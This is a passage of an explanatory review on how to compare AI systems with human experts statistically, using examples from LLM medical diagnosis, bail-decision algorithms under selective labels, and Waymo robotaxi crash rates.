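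The same lead of nine could be convincing if the two had differed on only 17 patients, split 13 to 4, because the p-value would then be just under 0.05. A study should therefore publish the split, since the two totals are not enough to judge the result. Brodeur and colleagues did so when they compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 of the journal's cases. o1-preview's list was better in 17 cases, worse in 5 and equally good in 48. Its list contained the right or a very close diagnosis in 62 cases, compared with 51 for GPT-4 (McNemar's test, p = 0.015).

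The analysis of the emergency patients used a mixed-effects model, a regression that can account for some patients being harder to diagnose than others. It found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. This is reasonable evidence that o1 did better at triage than these two physicians, but weaker evidence about physicians in general. The sample of 76 patients was small, and the sample of two physicians was much smaller. At admission, the physicians differed from each other by seven patients, while o1 led the better one by only two.

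The non-significant difference at admission doesn't establish that the AI and the physicians performed equally well, although the letter to *Science* calls them "equivalent" at that stage. To show that an AI is good enough to replace or check a physician, researchers use a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the AI's accuracy minus the physician's must lie above −5 points.

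The invented triage split gives o1 a lead of 11.8 points, with an interval from about −1 to +24. That result would pass this test even though it doesn't show that o1 is better. Suppose that at admission o1 and the physician differed on 14 patients, with o1 right on 8 and the physician right on 6. The interval would run from about −7 to +12, and o1 would fail the test although it was right more often. The data would be compatible with o1 being slightly worse than the physician, about as good or considerably better.

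Researchers need to fix the margin before they see the data, so that they can't pick one the result happens to satisfy. They should also name one main comparison in advance, because three stages and two physicians make six comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one came out significant by luck alone.

The margin also determines how many cases the study needs. If the two sides disagree on a third of cases and the AI is truly 12 points better, about 180 cases give an 80% chance of a significant result. With 76 cases, the study would miss the difference more than half the time. Detecting a 5-point lead, or showing that an equally good AI is no more than 5 points worse, takes more than 1,000 cases. Few studies with expert graders have been nearly that large.

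### The critics and the replies

The outside experts who commented through the Science Media Centre mostly praised the method. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called it exemplary, but objected that the model had only text, without images, a heart tracing or a patient to look at. Faisal also doubted how far results from Boston apply to an elderly patient with a head injury in London. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model misdiagnosed. Its errors could be concentrated among the elderly, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms.

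The researchers concede much of this, listing the restriction to text as a limitation and saying that performance may vary with the place and the patients. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports comments from Adam Rodman, a senior author, who said the study tested whether the models' diagnostic skill holds up on real clinical data, beyond tidy written cases. Rodman sees the model as "a second set of eyes" that might catch a doctor's error early. He thinks it is poor at gathering information from many places, which doctors do by examining patients and phoning people.

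This answers the objection about text fairly well, since a second opinion can work from the notes, but it doesn't answer Xing's objection. At triage o1 was wrong about 25 patients, which is too few to break down by age or language with any confidence, so that would take a much larger sample. A hospital would need to know that the model isn't much worse for some of its patients before an average lead of 12 points could reassure it.

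The models in the study date from 2024, and outsiders can't simply repeat the emergency test with newer ones because the patients' records are private. Results from other tests are mixed. HealthDay (2026) reports that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found state-of-the-art models highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities. That finding is compatible with the triage result, where listing possibilities was the whole task, because a model can do this poorly and still do it better than the physicians it is compared with. At triage, o1's list lacked the right diagnosis for a third of the patients.

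### When the AI has to choose the tests

In all these experiments, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Microsoft, made those decisions part of the task. The team turned 304 of the journal's cases into simulations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only on request.

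The gatekeeper also generates plausible results for tests that the real patient never had. In early trials it returned "not available", from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, its replies might contain hints, so physicians reviewed 508 of them. They flagged eight as possible problems but concluded that none had leaked the answer. A third model scored the final diagnoses, and its scores agreed well with physicians' scores (kappa 0.87 for human answers and 0.70 for the AI's). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the model had been too strict.

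Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 on its own pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

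Nori and colleagues estimated the average cost per patient from a US health system's prices. The AI figures below cover all 304 cases, and the physicians' figures cover the 56 most recent.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
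| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. An evaluation that supplied all the test results in advance would have missed this. The panel of simulated doctors mainly reduced spending. With no budget set, it cut o3's costs by 40%, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, though weaker models gained more from the panel.

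The developers kept those 56 recent cases hidden from themselves until they had finalised the system, which guards against tuning it to the test. Most of the cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, which guards against memorisation. MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones. Newer models may have seen the same cases in training, so testing them on these cases may no longer guard against memorisation.

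The physicians' score of 19.9% is the weakest part of the 2025 comparison. The 21 participants had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, who in practice might refer such cases to a specialist. They weren't allowed to use the internet, because the cases and their answers are online. The organisers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent about 12 minutes on each.

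The version that *Science* published in October 2026 improves on this. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives an accuracy of 83% for MAI-DxO, 36% for generalists who could use textbooks and internet searches, and 22% for generalists who could not. The AI was about four times as accurate as the physicians in 2025, but only 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up in 2026, entirely because the physicians did better. A lead of 47 points is still very large, and it's hard to see how longer sessions alone could close it. But as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the comparison again left out specialists, who usually handle such cases. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so much of the improvement was again due to stronger underlying models.

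Microsoft also tested the system on data from patients admitted through US emergency departments, and 박 reports 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians in that test. This result is more relevant to ordinary hospitals than the journal's puzzles, which Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes as "highly unusual and confusing". The preprint's puzzles included no patient who was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might score well on the puzzles but do considerable harm in a general practice.

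Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they counted the price of tests but left out the risk and discomfort of invasive procedures and the wait for results. In the simulation a biopsy result arrives at once, whereas in an emergency the patient may get worse while the doctors wait for it. A simulation meant for critical decisions would need to track time and have the patient deteriorate if treatment comes too late.

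## Comparing decisions when some outcomes are never seen

In the diagnostic experiments, every patient eventually had a diagnosis against which graders could score both the physicians and the AI. Many bail decisions can't be scored this way, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court if released. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues call this selective labels, because the outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) exist only for the cases that a human decision selected.

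When an algorithm would release a person whom the judge jailed, the court has no record of how that person would have behaved if released. This problem doesn't arise when the algorithm would jail a person whom the judge released, because the court's records show whether that person went on to cause trouble.

Researchers who estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants can be badly wrong. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with gang tattoos. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants with identical records. The 60 without a tattoo have a 10% risk of missing a court date, and the 40 with one have a 50% risk. The judge jails everyone with a tattoo. Because the records don't mention tattoos, an algorithm that learns from the 60 released defendants will give all 100 a risk of 10%. If a court then released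 all 100, 26 of them would miss a court date instead of the expected 10.

High accuracy among released defendants doesn't show that an algorithm would improve on the judge, because that also depends on how well the judge already ranks defendants. Even a weak algorithm would help if the judge released people at random, but a very accurate one could add nothing if the judge already ranked everyone perfectly.

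### Contraction

A method called contraction gets around the problem by letting the algorithm jail people a judge released, but never release people a judge jailed. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 830, of whom 130 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 760, of whom 117 miss one.

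Researchers take the lenient judge's 830 released defendants and rank them by the algorithm's estimate of their risk. They then remove the 70 riskiest, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 760, as many as the strict judge released. If 35 of the 70 missed a court date, then 95 of the remaining 760 did, compared with 117 of the strict judge's 760. The court recorded every outcome in this calculation. Since both sides release the same number of people, the difference reflects how well they rank defendants rather than how cautious they are.

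Kleinberg and colleagues applied the method in New York City, where the choice of judge depends mostly on who is working that day. They trained a model on 80% of 554,689 bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and tested it on the rest. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome is a missed court date. The paper calls this "crime" for short, which makes its headline results easy to misread.

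The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The other four groups released between 6.6 and 22.3 percentage points fewer. The table shows averages for those four groups, compared with the most lenient group.

| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
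| Algorithm, preventing as many missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The algorithm could thus have achieved the stricter judges' results with about half the extra jailing. Most of the extra people the stricter judges jailed were not among the riskiest. The second most lenient group of judges could have drawn all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but it drew only a third from those defendants. Judges also released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

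The method overstates the algorithm's performance if lenient judges are unusually good at spotting danger signs that the records leave out, because those judges have already jailed the people whom the algorithm would have misjudged. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened better, the model would have underestimated the risk in the second group. Its predictions were about right, so the lenient judges' skill is unlikely to explain much of the result.

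However, contraction tests an algorithm that adds detentions to those of a lenient judge, who has already jailed 17% of defendants, so it doesn't test AI alone. It also can't show what would happen if more defendants were released than the most lenient judges release.

### Replacing the judge entirely

To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the outcomes of jailed defendants using those of released defendants with similar records. The tattoo example shows how this step can go wrong. They estimated that the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by about 25% while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates, and with almost no change in the racial make-up of those in jail.

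They then made the much harsher assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed a court date if released. Even so, there would be about 14% fewer missed dates, which is 58% of the original reduction, or about 18% fewer people in jail, which is 44% of the original reduction. Most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. Some guesswork remains about people whom only the stricter judges jailed, but the finding doesn't depend entirely on the tattoo problem being small.

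The judges did worse than the algorithm even though they could see more. To find out why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the records, and used its predictions to rank defendants for release. This model did better than the judges it imitated. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were therefore mostly adding noise, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, rather than using valuable private knowledge.

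New York's judges already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the comparison is between an algorithm and judges with a simpler tool. The algorithm also improved on judges' decisions outside the city, though the gains were smaller. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the estimated reduction was either 18.8% in missed court dates and rearrests combined or 24.5% in the number of people jailed.

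### Extrapolating across judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release or detain each defendant. The algorithm was a simple points score based on facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues asked whether these overrides improved decisions.

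The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. Judges had jailed some of the defendants the algorithm would release, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They used 37,855 cases, which the court's rota had assigned almost at random to 62 judges.

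The estimate starts with all defendants at or below a certain score. For each judge, the researchers calculate what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released then missed a court date or were arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. Suppose three judges release 85%, 90% and 95% of the group and see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. So if the algorithm released everyone up to that score, the expected misconduct rate would be about 15%.

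Repeating this for many scores gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used. The researchers then compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's expected rate at the same release rate, and adjust for luck, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, with a standard error of 0.5. That is large relative to the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

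Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. This result is much less secure. They estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if the court released everyone, and therefore also if it released people at random. That is only 1.2 points below the actual rate, and the estimate has a standard error of 1.0.

The results rely heavily on the straight line. If the researchers had assumed only that between none and all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The line could also make releasing everyone look safer than it is if the most lenient judges happened to be the most skilled, because their defendants would have unusually low misconduct rates.

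However, the line usually needn't extend far, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everyone. In another version of the analysis, the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The main finding is therefore fairly convincing, although it still depends on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in that city required them to do so, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society.

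The 10% who did better are real examples of Meehl's experts who know when to declare an exception. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, but chose different cases. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Judges' performance was also fairly consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after adjusting for noise. A court could therefore benefit from allowing some judges more discretion than others if it could identify them reliably, but most individual estimates in this study are too imprecise for that.

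### Randomising the advice

Contraction and extrapolation both depend on differences between judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this dependence by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice. Apart from chance variation, they can measure exactly how much the advice changes the number of errors, even though nobody can count all the errors in either group.

A miss here means that the judge released a person who then had a new arrest. Misses are visible in the records. A false alarm means that the judge demanded cash bail from a person who would have had no new arrest after a release without bail, and nobody can see these directly. But everyone who would have had no new arrest falls into one of two groups. The judge either releases them, which is a true negative, or demands bail, which is a false alarm. Therefore

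true negatives + false alarms = everyone who would have had no new arrest.

Random assignment makes the total on the right the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge sees the advice. If the number of true negatives falls by five, the number of false alarms must rise by five:

change in false alarms = −(change in true negatives).

The running text of the published article leaves out the minus sign, but its formal theorem and the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues include it.

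In an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group, the results might look like this.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 680 | −20 |
| New arrest after release (misses) | 140 | 125 | −15 |
| No new arrest after release (true negatives) | 560 | 555 | −5 |
| Needless bail demands (false alarms) | unknown | unknown | +5 |

If 750 people in each group would have had no new arrest, false alarms rose from 190 to 195. If the number was 700, they rose from 140 to 145, which is the same increase of five. As a share of all cases, misses fell by 1.5 percentage points and false alarms rose by 0.5. The advice prevented three misses for every false alarm it added, so it helps if a false alarm is less than three times as bad as a miss.

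A real trial with these numbers wouldn't settle the matter, because the fall in misses is about as large as its standard error.

The method also assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for example, a judge told people about their high scores and some changed their behaviour as a result. Advice in one case must also not influence the judge in the next, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests. But the method needs no assumption about what the judge knows or how the judge uses it, so noticing details such as an arrestee's tattoos would not bias the result.

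### Why AI alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decision. Researchers know what it would have recommended in every case, but they don't know how people the judge did not release would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. They can calculate only a range, or bounds, for how the algorithm alone compares with the judge.

Suppose the algorithm would have released 640 of the 1,000 people in the group without advice. Where the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same errors, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

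The judge released 140 people from whom the algorithm would have demanded bail. Of these, 50 had a new arrest and 90 did not, so the algorithm would have avoided 50 misses and added 90 false alarms. The judge also demanded bail from 80 people whom the algorithm would have released. If *u* of them would have had a new arrest, the algorithm would have added *u* misses and avoided 80 − *u* false alarms. Compared with the judge, the algorithm's totals change as follows:

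misses: *u* − 50

false alarms: 90 − (80 − *u*) = 10 + *u*

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 80, the algorithm might make 40 fewer errors than the judge or 120 more.

The group with advice narrows this range. Suppose that judges who saw the advice released 590 of the 640 people whom the algorithm would have released, and that 97 of those released had a new arrest while 493 did not. Because assignment was random, the 640 in the group without advice should be similar, so if all of them had been released, at least 97 would have had a new arrest and at least 493 would not. The judge without advice released 560 of them, of whom 90 had a new arrest and 470 did not. So of the 80 who were not released, at least 7 would have had a new arrest and at least 23 would not, which puts *u* between 7 and 57.

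The algorithm would now make between 26 fewer and 74 more errors than the judge. It would cause between 17 and 67 more false alarms, but it might have up to 43 fewer misses. The judge is sure to be better only if a false alarm is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a miss, because then 17 extra false alarms outweigh 43 avoided misses.

Stronger assumptions would give an exact answer. To get one, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded facts account for who was released, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. If judges act on things that aren't in the records, such as a defendant's tattoos, the first assumption fails and this paper too offers only a range.

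### The Wisconsin trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues found with these methods that the risk score's advice did not measurably improve the Dane County judge's decisions. They also found that decisions based on the score alone, or made by Llama 3, were harsher than the judge's and did not significantly reduce misses. Their interim data cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

The researchers also looked for cases in which advice might be worth giving. They found a benefit only where the scores for missing court and for a new arrest were both fairly high and the system flagged a risk of violence. Giving advice in just those cases would reduce the judge's overall error rate by only about one percentage point.

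These error counts are based only on what a person would do if released without cash bail. A bail demand counts as correct if that person would have been arrested again, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. Some people pay the bail, go home and are arrested again anyway. A false alarm is also less serious here than in a study that counts actual detention, because some people who face a needless bail demand never spend a night in jail as a result.

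### Why the bail studies disagree

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm would have done better than most judges. In Wisconsin, it would have caused more false alarms and had no proven advantage.

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | New York City | Large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Algorithm | Model trained on local cases | Points score developed locally | Public Safety Assessment |
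| Human side | Judges with a checklist | Judges with the algorithm's advice | Judges with and without advice |
| Main outcome | Missed court date | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Algorithm's severity | Same as the judges' | Same as each judge's | Harsher than the judge's |

The last difference is probably the most important. In the Wisconsin cases without advice, the judge demanded bail from 238 of 943 people, while the risk score would have recommended it for 344. With 106 more people flagged for bail, the score would produce more false alarms than the judge unless those it flagged included at least 106 more people who would have had a new arrest. The extra false alarms therefore show that the recommendations were harsh, but not that the score is worse than the judge at ranking people by risk, which is what the other two studies measured.

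A county that must either follow its current recommendations or ignore them needs the Wisconsin kind of comparison. A county that can adjust the threshold for recommending bail should also find out how the score performs when the threshold is set to release as many defendants as the judge does. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate any rule whose decisions can be calculated for each case, so it could test a more lenient threshold on their data. The choice of comparison matters little in the mid-Atlantic city, because the algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%.

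Differences in the algorithms' sophistication don't explain the pattern, because the mid-Atlantic points score predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model of the kind used in New York. Local data may matter more, since the algorithms in both cities were built from local cases. Llama 3 is a general language model that received only the risk score's inputs and an instruction to decide.

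The judges may have differed too. If one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, a county with only a few judges could have better judges than average by chance, and a trial in a single county can't rule this out.

The studies also test different effects of advice. Angelova and colleagues show that judges with advice did worse than the advice alone, but those judges might have done even worse without it. Only the Wisconsin trial compared judges with and without advice, and there the advice changed few decisions. Advice had more influence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, in which the economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge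 expects from a decision, as well as supplying information. For instance, a judge who can point to a recommendation may expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Advice could therefore change many decisions without making judges any better at predicting risk.

The results that favour algorithms need stronger assumptions. Both use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by other judges would have behaved, so both could be wrong in the same direction if lenient judges have skill that the data don't capture. The checks in New York and the best- and worst-case analysis in the mid-Atlantic city suggest this isn't a large problem. On balance, a well-designed local algorithm probably ranks defendants better than most judges, but a badly chosen threshold can cancel out that advantage.

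### When nobody can supply the missing outcomes

For some decisions, there are no lenient deciders and advice cannot be randomised. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The death may even seem to confirm a pessimistic forecast that was wrong. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the usual way when such a patient's outcome is certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened when it is not.

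This is better than leaving out the uncertain patients, for whom a forecast often matters most. But the model's score for these patients measures agreement with experts, so it can't show that the model predicts better than the experts do.

Another option is to collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with the risk of very bad results, calculates the range of risks that fits the available data and how much each additional outcome would narrow that range. Dividing the narrowing by the cost of obtaining the outcome shows which outcomes to collect first. A hospital could give a definitive test to a sample of patients whom its doctors would normally send home untested. A bail court would have to release some people whom the judge wanted to jail, which few courts would agree to.

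## Comparing accident rates in continuous operation

A driver makes thousands of small decisions on an ordinary trip, and almost none leaves a record. Researchers can't give each one to a person and a computer and compare the answers, as they can with a patient's file. Instead, they divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. The miles measure exposure, the opportunity for something to go wrong, and a crash count without them can mislead. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had 16 crashes in 2023 that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But its cars drove more than four times as far the second year, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

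Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated these rates in *Rise of the machines*, a study paid for by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Waymo researchers wrote the other main study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo updates the results on its website. The two groups are not fully independent, because Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and both groups rely on Waymo's crash reports to the federal regulator and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

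The cars in both studies have nobody in the driver's seat, so the studies come close to testing AI alone, though remote staff can still advise a car in unclear situations.

### Building the human baseline

A fair baseline covers human drivers in the same places and years as the self-driving vehicles, on the same kinds of road and in the same kinds of vehicle. It also has to count the same events as crashes, which is the hardest part. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required companies to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those.

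Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads for 2021 to 2024, and judged 25 clearly reportable and another 39 possibly reportable. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
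|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported contact | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Clearly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, the more cautious of the other two.

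The researchers' sorting may still undercount reportable crashes slightly. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the reports for 68% of the clearly reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of those the researchers rejected. They rejected so many that the total with police involvement is about 180, more than the 159 crashes they kept. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting police involvement instead would give about 83 crashes, or 59% fewer than human drivers. But police may pay more attention to a driverless car, so the true reduction is probably larger than 59%.

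Another easy mistake is to count crashes on one side and crashed vehicles on the other. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi's rate should be compared with the vehicle rate of 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the robotaxi look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

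Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes, using an NHTSA estimate that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. In data to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but Waymo acknowledges that a national average may not suit each city.

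The choice of area can matter even more. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human baseline at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is 4.56, still 3.6 times as high. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. In principle, Waymo's method better matches where its cars drive. If its baseline is about right, the 35% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found in San Francisco understates the true reduction.

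Both groups leave out freeways, but they match the remaining roads only roughly. Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither group could adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human drivers' mileage by hour of the day.

Even official mileage estimates can be doubtful. In Phoenix, the number of crashes by human drivers hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but their estimated mileage fell by 18%, which raised their crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but found that such jumps made little difference to their overall result.

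### What the studies found

Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, to January 2025, with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

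Waymo (2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury and 82% fewer with any injury. Teoh and colleagues estimated 68% fewer reportable crashes (interval 60% to 75%) from about 50 million miles. Their estimate includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt, so it doesn't conflict with Waymo's larger figures. For injury crashes alone, they found an 81% reduction without correcting for unreported crashes.

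In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was about 4% higher than that of human drivers. Its cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two reportable crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline, so the earlier result was very likely due to chance.

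Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. The Waymo had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's data. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the difference.

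All these figures compare robotaxis with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles people drive in that state. The nearest substitute comes from insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re analysed with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

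The results apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 comparison in San Francisco, found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers but a considerably higher one for its competitor Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), similar checks on Waymo's current competitors aren't possible because companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

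### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studies what kinds of crash driverless cars have rather than how many, so the comparison doesn't need mileage. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the written reports of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that files such reports, and then compared the driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

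Two differences remained under every severity criterion Jang used to select crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The finding about turns is less certain, because the official records offer no direct check on how well the language model recognised them.

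In a rear-end crash between two cars, one car strikes the other, so the striking and struck roles are equally common among human drivers. Driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle in front.

Each crash type's share of the total can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. If a car had twice as many crashes of every kind, the shares would stay the same. If it braked so abruptly that other drivers often hit it from behind, every other kind of crash would make up a smaller share without becoming rarer. Jang's results are more convincing alongside the crash rates, which show a similar pattern. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, which is a much smaller reduction.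 We would expect this difference if the cars rarely drive into others but can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Jang also found two problems with the data. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Companies often tow their own cars after minor damage, and the excess disappears when only a tow of the other vehicle counts. The companies' wording also influenced the language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result.

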